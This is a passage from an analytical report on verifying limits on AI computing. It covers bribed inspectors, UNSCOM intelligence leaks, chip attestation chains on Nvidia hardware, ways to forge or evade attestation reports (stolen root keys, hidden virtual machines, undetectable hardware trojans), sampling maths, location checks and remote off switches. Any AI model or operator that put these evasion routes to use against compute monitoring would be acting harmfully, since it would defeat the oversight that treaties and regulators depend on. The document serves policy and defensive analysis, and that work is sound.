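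The engineering colleges could also remeasure the same chimney. A second team can recheck a data centre that Northland has declared, but not a hidden one that an inspector took a bribe to overlook.

Bribery is also a larger threat when the party being inspected is a state. Suppose an inspector cares only about money. Let b be the chance that a second team exposes a false report, and V the amount the inspector would then lose. The inspector will refuse any bribe smaller than bV. If b is 0.2 and V is $100,000, a bribe of just over $20,000 is enough. The plants in Gujarat were small or medium-sized, with reported capital of less than about $2 million, so a threat of this size could restrain them. A state might offer $10 million, and with the same b the inspector would refuse only if they had more than $50 million to lose, which is far more than any salary. Inspectors of states therefore need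 other reasons to stay honest, such as principle or fear of prison, or must work beside inspectors from a rival state, whom the briber would also have to corrupt.

### Intelligence gathering through UNSCOM

Weapons inspectors learn things that foreign governments badly want to know, whereas a sample of factory wastewater is of little use to anyone except the regulator. Misuse of what weapons inspectors learn is therefore as serious a concern as regulatory capture. The best-documented case involves the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the UN set up after the 1991 Gulf War to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons.

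By the mid-1990s UNSCOM was eavesdropping on Iraqi security units to learn where Iraq was hiding weapons. According to Time, the inspector Scott Ritter, a former United States Marine, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to supply radio scanners, which inspectors at first carried in backpacks. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his colleagues feared that this was becoming too dangerous, since a search would have exposed the inspectors. UNSCOM also depended on governments to read what it collected. Ritter told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that operators sent encrypted Iraqi signals by satellite to Bahrain, where the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) decoded and interpreted them and sent them back.

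The United States government admitted to part of this in January 1999. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the US had intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. The Arms Control Association says American officials gave Butler and his deputy the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

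Officials defended the arrangement. UN resolutions had called on states to help UNSCOM with intelligence, and the officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its weapons and its regime. In Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999), officials describe the information as a byproduct of the inspectors' work and deny that they had worked with UNSCOM to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. According to CBS News, a White House spokesman later told reporters that nobody had pursued regime change with intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM. In these statements, the officials address what the government did with the information but do not dispute that it kept information UNSCOM never saw.

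A more serious allegation followed in March, when Gellman (1999) reported, citing government employees and documents, that American intelligence services had placed agents and spying equipment in UN teams for three years, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to listen to the Iraqi military. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* says technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and State Department refused to comment directly. The account is well sourced, but it lacks the official confirmation that the January reports had. Ritter's claim that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM since 1992 is a separate allegation.

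If Gellman's account is right, Iraq could have asked Butler whether the inspectors' equipment was spying on its army and received an honest but false answer. So what information can be carried away matters for anyone who lends the verifier staff, installs its equipment or decodes its data, as well as for the verifier itself. The case also shows that a state can have something to hide from inspectors and still be right to fear them. Evidence that Northland is cheating would not show that its complaints about spying are invented, nor would evidence of spying show that Northland is complying.

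### Access that reveals targets

Even if every UNSCOM inspector had been loyal to the UN, Iraq would have had a reason to worry about accurate reports. An inspector who enters a base to count missiles may also learn where they are and how to attack them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is this conflict between letting a rival see enough to be sure that a state is complying and keeping that state secure. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which summarises a talk by Vaynman, notes that monitoring can reveal "other capabilities or targets".

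The argument depends on the minimum access the relying party needs and the maximum the bound actor will allow. The relying party must be able to tell whether the bound actor is cheating, but the bound actor will refuse any access that leaves it too exposed to attack. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can satisfy both sides, even if both would rather not pay for an arms race. A promise not to exploit the information would not help, for the reason Fearon gave about rising powers. Once the inspecting side knows where the other side's missiles are, it may have more to gain from breaking the agreement than from keeping it.

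To illustrate this with more invented figures for Northland and Southland, suppose the treaty is worth 0.15 to Northland, before counting what Northland loses when inspectors learn its secrets.

| Access | Chance of detecting a violation, q | Northland's loss from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensors only | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Inspectors in agreed rooms | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Inspectors anywhere | 0.90 | 0.30 |

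As before, let Northland gain 1 from an undetected violation and lose 2 if the verifier catches it, and let the chance of capture be 0.1. Southland then needs q to be above 0.37 to deter cheating. Remote sensors fall short of that, and free access would harm Northland more than the treaty would benefit it, but inspections in agreed rooms suit both states. If the gain from cheating doubles to 2, Southland needs q to be above 0.56. Only free access achieves that, so Northland will not sign, even though no inspector has lied or taken a bribe and both governments may be negotiating in good faith.

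The two limits can change in practice. A device that reveals only whether Northland is over the cap would raise q without adding much exposure. Politics can change the limits too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. So the tradeoff makes intrusive inspection rare and difficult, but not impossible.

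### Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The same tradeoff has become acute in Iran. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites subject to IAEA inspection. Iran then restricted the inspectors' access, and further strikes followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Before the first attacks, the agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a bomb. Iran has not said what happened to this uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025 and in the latest quarter visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

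Iran blames the attackers for the disruption. Its ambassador to the agency argued on 19 November 2026 that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect and blames the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so it is a good source for the government's position but a poor one for whether that position is justified. Earlier that month, the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that a deputy foreign minister had said Iran would let inspectors into the damaged sites only if the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's demands.

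The agency's board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years. At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, urged Iran to grant immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A report of 13 November acknowledged that the situation after the attacks was unprecedented, but said that because Iran had not cooperated, the agency could not rule out the diversion of declared nuclear material from peaceful use. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* describes its proposal for a gradual return, starting with technical measures. At the board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran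 of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remained.

Grossi bases his argument on Iran's obligations, and Iran objects because of what may happen if it meets them. Both arguments have force. If inspectors located the uranium, they could help show that none of it had gone into a weapon. But they would also reveal its location to the board's members, and the United States, which is pressing for inspections, has already bombed the sites. Iran's fear is reasonable even if every inspector is honest. However, a government that had moved the uranium to build a bomb would give the same reasons for keeping inspectors out, so the refusal is weak evidence either way.

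The agency has handled its own ignorance well by reporting what it could not establish and why. A captured or timid verifier might have presented the visits to Bushehr as general reassurance, and a hostile one might have called the missing uranium proof of a weapons programme. Its reporting is useful evidence of the agency's honesty, but it does not restore the relying parties' ability to detect a violation. A gradual return of inspectors would limit how much Iran exposes at each step, but it would not stop anyone from attacking again, and the agency cannot promise that no one will.

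### Auditors of AI companies

An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor has the same power over that auditor as a Gujarat plant had over its auditor under the old rules. A regulator could remove that power by assigning auditors at random, fixing their fees and having a second team repeat some of the tests. But random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the study. With only two or three, an auditor could be fairly sure of getting the same client again and might go easy on it.

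Some findings are also harder to check by repeating the work. A second team can rerun a fixed test on the same version of a model and compare the scores. But two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If a regulator paid bonuses for agreement, auditors might only learn to guess what their colleagues would say.

Auditors who work inside a company for months will see more than those who visit for a day, but they may also come to share its outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman, Loewenstein and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging, because better incentives changed what the same audit firms reported. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment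 is weak evidence about auditors who share an office with the staff they judge. Long stays also expose more company secrets, which gives even a compliant company a reason to restrict what auditors see.

These reforms would not make an incompetent auditor competent. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into computers has to keep the test network separate from the internet. If it fails to, the model could attack a real company's machines, however independent the evaluator is. The audit reforms in Gujarat worked because the auditors already knew how to sample chimney emissions. Before trusting an AI evaluator because it is independent, a relying party should ask for evidence that it can do its job safely, such as an outside review of its test network and its record of past mistakes.

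## Checking what a chip reports about itself

Inspectors are expensive and some take bribes, so several proposals would have AI chips report the evidence themselves. These reports were the weak point of design A, because Northland could probably get the vendor to sign false ones. To judge a real scheme, Southland needs to know how a chip signs its reports and who else could produce its signature.

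The holder of a private key can use it to add a digital signature to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

### From a fused key to a signed report

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how attestation works on Nvidia's H100. The main steps are similar on other makers' chips, though the details differ.

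1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret key into tiny fuses on the chip. Each chip has its own key, which nobody can change later and which only one security processor on the chip can read. Southland must believe that the factory kept no copy.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. That firmware then checks the next piece before loading it, and so on. This is secure boot. Southland must believe that the permanent code works and that the maker signs only honest firmware.
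3. The chip measures what it has loaded by computing a hash of each piece of firmware and each important setting. It also combines its fused secret with some of these measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key. Southland must believe that the measurements cover everything that could affect the chip's behaviour.
4. Southland asks for a report and includes a fresh random number in the request, so that Northland cannot send back an old one. The chip lists its measurements and signs the list with the attestation key. Southland must believe that this key has never left the chip.
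5. Southland checks a chain of five certificates. In each certificate, the holder of one key vouches for another key, and the chain ends at Nvidia's root key. Southland's software uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case Northland's computer supplies a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the others. Southland must believe that Nvidia vouches only for genuine chips.
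6. The hashes mean nothing until Southland compares them with a list of approved values. The list also comes from Nvidia, so Southland must believe that the software on it is harmless.

Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies the chip's identity, runs the revocation service and publishes the approved values. Southland carries out many separate checks, but most of them depend on trusting Nvidia and the factory that makes its chips.

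The H100 also depends on a second maker, because it works with a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the rest of the system) running on an AMD or Intel processor that issues its own report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same arrangement on Nvidia's newer chips. Whoever relies on the reports checks one from Intel and one from Nvidia together, and the AI chip releases the session keys only if its certificates are valid. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine effectively defeats the AI chip's protection too, so Southland must trust both makers.

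Southland can't tell from any of this where the chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A chip could show its rough location by answering timed messages from servers around the world. But Scher and Thiergart observe that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could answer from somewhere else.

### Who could sign a false report

Suppose an Nvidia employee, or an intelligence agency that had broken into the company, used the root key to certify a key created on an ordinary laptop. The laptop could then sign a report that an H100 in Northland was running approved software. The report would pass all of Southland's checks, even if the H100 did not exist.

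Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of this technology to accept, because whoever can certify a key can in principle produce valid reports of any measurements without having the chip. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the protected areas that these chips create.) She wrote the essay during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published it, but the views are her own.

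Stealing a single chip's key is less serious than stealing the root key, because the thief can forge only that chip's reports, and only until someone notices and revokes its certificate. A thief with the root key could forge reports from any number of nonexistent chips, and revoking that key would also invalidate the reports of every genuine chip that depends on it.

The maker could also, without forging a key, sign firmware that leaves some activity out of its reports. This firmware would have a different hash, but the maker also publishes the list of approved hashes and could add the new one. As a partial remedy, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states start up a compliant machine together and record the approved values themselves. This would stop the maker from quietly adding a version later, but it would not reveal a fault in the version they recorded.

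### What a true report leaves out

Even if every key is safe and every report is true, Northland may be using its chips for something it has not reported. Each report covers one protected virtual machine, and the software that manages a data centre can start others. Northland could run an approved AI service in one virtual machine and an unmonitored program in a second. The hardware isolates each machine to protect its user's privacy, so the first machine cannot detect the second or include it in its report.

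Gloria Z estimates how much unreported computing could matter. If a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and 1% of this capacity goes unreported, the unreported share equals 100 chips doing 10^17 operations a second between them. They would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has drafted, in roughly 100 days (more exactly, 116). Real training runs do not keep chips fully busy, and at 40% of full speed the run would take about 290 days. Either way, a verifier who accounted for 99% of the computing could miss a violation within a year.

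The calculation also shows how accurate the verifier has to be. All 10,000 chips together could do about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, so to rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations, the verifier must account for all but about 0.3% of that capacity. With a million chips, the margin shrinks to 0.003%. A fixed threshold becomes harder to check as Northland builds more data centres.

Reports can also omit part of what they are supposed to describe. The measurements usually record how the software started, and a setting that nobody thought to measure may change how the software behaves afterwards. An operator can exploit such a gap without breaking any cryptography. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem when it audited WhatsApp's system for private AI processing.

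Baker and colleagues propose ways to close these gaps. A chip could issue a signed certificate for every job and keep a count of them in memory that only trusted software can change, so that Northland could not delete one unnoticed. To stop Northland from replacing the firmware between reports, Southland could request reports at random times and require each answer sooner than anyone could restore the original firmware. The certificates could also record how many chip-hours each job used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and if Southland knows how many chips there are, the certificates should add up to nearly that total. But repairs and idle time might explain a gap of 1%, which is 72,000 chip-hours. Gloria Z lists accounting for all computing among the problems with "no settled design".

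### Trust in the vendor

Gloria Z concludes that secure hardware that can't be audited has "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors". Ideally, she says, anyone could check every item using public information. Giving an auditor access to the factory would fall short of this, because everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

Gu and colleagues' work supports her view. Although they had H100s to experiment on, they had to infer how the system works from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. Nvidia said in a talk that one processor on the chip performs attestation, but named a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor does it, although they think it makes no difference to security. They also found that 1,042 fields in the chip's control registers remained readable from outside in protected mode. Nvidia has not published documentation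 explaining what each one does. This does not suggest that Nvidia has hidden anything harmful there, but an outsider would have difficulty telling if it had.

Shifting trust to the vendor may still help Southland, depending on the vendor's interests and which government has power over it. The more of the chip Southland can check itself, the less it has to guess about either.

### Comparing a chip with its design

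Software is easier to check than hardware. If a company publishes its source code and build instructions, anyone can build the program and confirm that its hash matches the one in the chip's report. The chip itself has no such hash, so someone has to take it apart to check it.

Baker and colleagues describe how to check a finished chip against its design. The maker first discloses the design, either publicly or under conditions that protect its secrets. Technicians then remove the chip's layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the design. This destroys the chip. A modern chip can have about 100 layers, so the work could be slow, but technicians could save time by cutting many copies down to different layers and scanning them all at once. They could also scan only the part that handles security.

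The security component can be small and have an open design. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish such designs, and Gloria Z reports that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebook laptops. She had been pessimistic about open hardware until she saw companies supporting these projects. But even a perfect security component is useless if the rest of the chip can bypass it. Baker and colleagues say the verifier would need to confirm that the component is connected to the other circuits and is not a decoy.

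A chip may also match its published design exactly and still be unsafe if the designer put a backdoor in the design. Scanning cannot reveal such a backdoor, so experts have to study the design, attack it and, where possible, prove mathematically that it does what it should. These proofs take a lot of labour and are difficult for complex chips, which is another reason to keep the security component simple.

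Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, compared images of four chips of different generations with the chips' designs to look for alterations. They found 37 of 40 deviations, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The three they missed were on the chips with the smallest features, and today's AI chips have even smaller ones. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later found that some alterations cannot be seen in such images, although stricter design rules could remove much of the danger.

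### How many chips to test

Since scanning destroys the chip, Southland can test only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a dishonest factory might alter only some of the chips in a batch, so a clean sample does not prove that the rest are clean.

The formula for finding false records applies here too. Suppose someone has altered 1% of a large stock of chips and the test never misses an alteration. The chance that n randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. Testing 299 random chips therefore gives Southland a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, almost regardless of the size of the stock. If only 0.1% of the chips are altered, Southland needs to test 2,995.

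If the test catches an altered chip only with probability s, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − 0.01s)^n, and Southland needs a larger sample.

| Chance that the test notices an altered chip | Chips needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 92.5% (37 in 40) | 323 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 10% | 2,995 |

The table assumes that misses happen at random, for example because some images are blurred. A capable opponent would choose an alteration that the test never detects and put it in every chip, so testing more chips would not help. If Southland thinks there is a 20% chance that Northland knows of such an alteration, testing 299 chips gives it a 76% chance of detecting tampering, and no number of chips can raise that above 80%. Beyond a few hundred chips, Southland would do better to spend its money on a different kind of test.

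Sampling is better at slowing a hidden training run than at ruling one out. If Northland needs 100 altered chips in a data centre of 10,000 to hide the run, Southland can probably find one by destroying a sample of about 300. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. If Northland altered only ten chips, Southland would have to destroy about a quarter of the data centre's chips to have the same chance of finding one, but the run would take more than three years.

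Southland must also choose the chips itself, at random, from those in use. If Northland or the factory chose them, Southland would learn nothing about the other chips.

### Shavit's plan for random inspections

An early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), centers on random inspection of chips. A chip's firmware would occasionally save a hash of the part of the AI model in its memory. The chip's owner would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would use the hashes to check that the record was genuine.

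Shavit thought that restraining a state would take physical inspections as well as attestation, because an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. He expected most ways of doing so to damage the chip visibly. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample of chips, either where they are installed or at a neutral site, to check the serial numbers, read the logs and look for tampering. Unlike scanning each layer of a chip, this inspection leaves it usable.

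Shavit's formula for the number of inspections resembles the one above. In its simplest form, where inspectors want to catch a run within T days and the run lasts that long, they need to sample

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − xg)

chips in each period. Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, x is the share of the owner's chips that took part, and g is the chance that a participating chip saved a hash during the period. If chips save one hash every ten days on average and T is 30, g is about 0.95.

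A training run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 121 H100s at full speed to finish in 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 chips, that is 0.12% of the stock, and inspectors need to sample about 2,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the run. For an owner with 10 million chips, they need to sample about 200,000 a month, because the same 121 chips are a smaller share of the stock. Larger runs are easier to catch. For a run about 30 times the size of GPT-3's, Shavit's figure for the owner of 100,000 chips falls from roughly 24,300 inspections a year to 771.

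He estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of that larger size across 10 million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many leading AI chips, so the estimate is out of date. He left two problems open. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features, and the chip maker, which writes the firmware, might conspire with the owner to disable the logging. He acknowledged that the second problem might be important for powerful states. Inspectors who check only for tampering after manufacture would miss it, because a chip with its logging disabled by the maker would look exactly as the maker intended.

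### Keys from several parties

Gloria Z suggests spreading trust across more keys. For example, Southland could accept a report only if it carried two signatures, one that traced back to the maker and one to a body the maker did not control. Stealing the maker's root key would then not be enough to forge a report.

This works only if the second key is as firmly attached to the chip as the first. If the maker installs both keys, it could keep copies of both. Another party could install its own key after manufacture, but Southland would have to trust that the party had put the key in a real chip and kept no copy. A physically unclonable function instead derives the key from tiny physical variations between chips, so nobody has to choose a secret and write it into the chip. Gloria Z sees this as the way to avoid having to trust anyone about where the keys came from. It would not solve the other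 problems, because a chip with a unique and genuine key can still run firmware that leaves things out of its reports.

### How secure the chips are now

Baker and colleagues consider the security features in current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust enough for a treaty. Individual researchers with little money have got around leading companies' protections in several cases. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware-based trust. That count may be high partly because people are looking harder, so it is weaker evidence than the successful attacks.

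They also report that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and that Nvidia had no programme to pay people who report flaws. The difficulty is partly commercial, because the same chip does the AI work and reports on it, so stronger security may make it slower or delay its release. Most customers are paying for speed. Gloria Z argues that demand for private AI services gives companies a reason to improve security, but that they gain little by protecting their chips against the most determined states.

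Gu and colleagues cite several 2025 papers in which researchers broke the security guarantees of AMD's and Intel's protected modes. The vendors must fix such flaws with firmware and microcode updates. Southland can see from a chip's report whether Northland has installed an update, and can reject reports from older versions, but it learns of a flaw only after someone has disclosed it. The vendors also do not claim that their protections withstand sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe its connections. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but much less so for Southland, because Northland has the chips in its own buildings and can spend as long as it likes attacking them.

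Baker and colleagues are still optimistic about verification as a whole. They found a plausible way to address every practical problem they identified. Some products have become more secure, and hackers now find it much harder to remove the restrictions on an up-to-date iPhone than they did a decade ago. The software that checks a treaty could also be far simpler than an ordinary operating system. Linux has millions of lines of code, while some open-source programs for isolating virtual machines have only tens of thousands. A security expert they interviewed thought one of these programs could be suitable for high-stakes use after extensive auditing. Companies and governments already want to protect AI models from theft, so people with no interest in a treaty may fund some of this work.

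Baker and colleagues are optimistic mainly because chips would be only one of six largely independent layers of verification. Two others use separate monitoring devices, and the remaining three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A forged report could fool Southland's software without affecting what an engineer in Northland knows about a secret project. This is a good argument for continuing verification even though chips are insecure, but it is not evidence that chips will become secure. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attack, and that states could probably get around the technical layers until there is much more progress. They suggest that states could start with the methods closest to ready and add chip reports later.

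## Judging chip makers and the governments behind them

Southland can test sample chips and record approved software itself, but the maker still designs the chip, signs its firmware and usually holds the root key. Southland therefore has to judge what the maker gains by enforcing a limit honestly, what it would gain by betraying those who rely on it, and which government can compel it. Even a company with strong commercial reasons to be honest may receive a government order that it can't refuse or disclose.

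### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold governments the machines that encrypted their diplomatic and military messages. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company in 1970, according to Greg Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020), a Washington Post investigation based on internal intelligence histories. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. More than 120 countries bought its equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American dictatorships and the Vatican.

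Buyers could see that the machines worked, because one machine turned a message into apparent nonsense and a matching machine turned it back. But American cryptologists had helped to design a mathematical weakness into many of the models. The output looked random, and ordinary tests of it would not have revealed the flaw, but someone who knew the flaw could break the encryption far faster than the buyer thought possible.

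Asking the staff did not help either, because most of them did not know who owned the company. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, but he had no secret to reveal. As with UNSCOM, an honest person could give a false assurance. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected the company's machines. The company sent a mathematician who was secretly working with American intelligence. He blamed an older voice scrambler and vouched for the main machines, and Argentina kept buying them.

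Switzerland's neutrality made the company look independent, but a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they suspected the company of having ties to the West. That suspicion probably protected them better than testing a machine would have.

Crypto AG deceived its customers even though exposure would have ruined it, because its owners valued reading customers' messages more than the profits. Anyone relying on a chip maker therefore has to find out who owns it before they can work out what it gains from honesty.

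### China's suspicion of Nvidia

Nvidia is a listed company with public accounts, and its shareholders would lose a lot if anyone found a back door (a hidden way to get into or control its chips). The more realistic worry is that the United States government could order Nvidia to add one.

China raised that worry openly on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for advanced chips to carry tracking functions, and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a back door.

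Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in off switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He rejected the comparison with features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those.

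Nvidia's denial is weak evidence, since a company with a back door in its chips would also deny it. Nvidia's commercial interest is better evidence that there is none. But a buyer would struggle to confirm that the chip has no hidden functions, because Nvidia leaves much of its hardware undocumented. China's regulator also had its own reason to complain, because China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

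### Checking where a chip is

The regulator was worried about the Chip Security Act, an American bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the bill did not specify a tracking method, and describes a popular one in which a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay.

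Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of querying it, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds is harder to interpret, because it might come from China or from a congested network in Malaysia.

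Nvidia has since built its own location software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes an early version that could locate GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) but could not disable them. Customers could choose whether to install it, so Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop smuggling.

Nvidia has gradually made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, less optional. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict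 guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for failing to comply, and the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's count, although the count includes other makers' chips and chips inside the United States.

The program that collects data for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can see what it sends. American auditors have less evidence to rely on. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the system supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, and that the company has not explained how it will verify location during audits. Because the attestation relies on Nvidia's own root certificates and checking service, as ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка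 ИИ-ускорителей* describes, an auditor still has to trust Nvidia.

Smugglers will not install the software on stolen or diverted chips. It can still help investigators by showing which chips are where they should be, so they can look for the others. They need a complete list of chips sold and a deadline for each one to report. Without a deadline, investigators cannot tell a chip in a smuggler's data centre from one still in a warehouse.

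The current text of the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A House committee passed the Act in March 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that it would also require chip makers to share credible information about diversion. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the Act in the final annual defence bill. As of 4 December it was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

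### Why an off switch is different

A chip maker that reports the location of its chips acts as a verifier. If it can also turn them off, it becomes an enforcer with power over everyone who bought them.

To stop a smuggler, a chip must shut down when ordered to, even if its owner objects. It would check the order's digital signature and shut down, whether its owner had broken a rule or only displeased the maker's government. A hospital that had kept every rule would be as exposed as a smuggler with the same model of chip, and could appeal only after its computers had stopped. A chip that needs regular licences from its maker gives the maker the same power, because the maker can decline to renew them.

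The danger from misuse grows with the number of buyers, while the benefit depends on how many would break the limit. Suppose 100 countries use the chips and two would each break the limit, causing a harm of 1 each. A perfect switch would prevent a total harm of 2. If misuse against a country causes a harm of 3, as in design C, the switch does more harm than good once the chance of misuse exceeds about 0.7% per country. In design C, where Southland faced one dangerous rival, that threshold was about 8.5%. Requiring several parties to approve each shutdown could reduce the chance of misuse, but every buyer would have to trust that arrangement.

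Nvidia's denial applies to its chips as it sells them today. The H100 accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the company could write an update that stopped the chip under certain conditions, and its government might order it to. Owners can protect themselves by refusing updates, but this leaves known security flaws unrepaired.

An off switch could also make location checks harder to introduce. China summoned Nvidia when American lawmakers had only proposed tracking, and it treated tracking and remote shutdown as one threat. Buyers will accept a location check more readily if they can confirm that the equipment cannot receive a shutdown command.

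### A maker with a reason not to look

Chinese officials suspected Nvidia of serving Washington, while members of Congress suspected the company of being too lenient with buyers who supplied China. Both could be right, because a chip maker might obey its government on one matter and protect its sales on another.

Under the export controls, the United States government relies on Nvidia to know its customers. But Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the buyer keeps it or sends it on to China. If a maker would earn $2 billion from a suspicious customer and sees a one-in-four chance that anyone will later prove it should have refused, only a penalty above $8 billion would deter it. Penalties for knowing violations can even discourage a maker from investigating, because ignorance is safer. American export rules try to prevent this by counting deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but investigators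 still have to prove the ignorance was deliberate.

Transformer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he conceded that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export laws.

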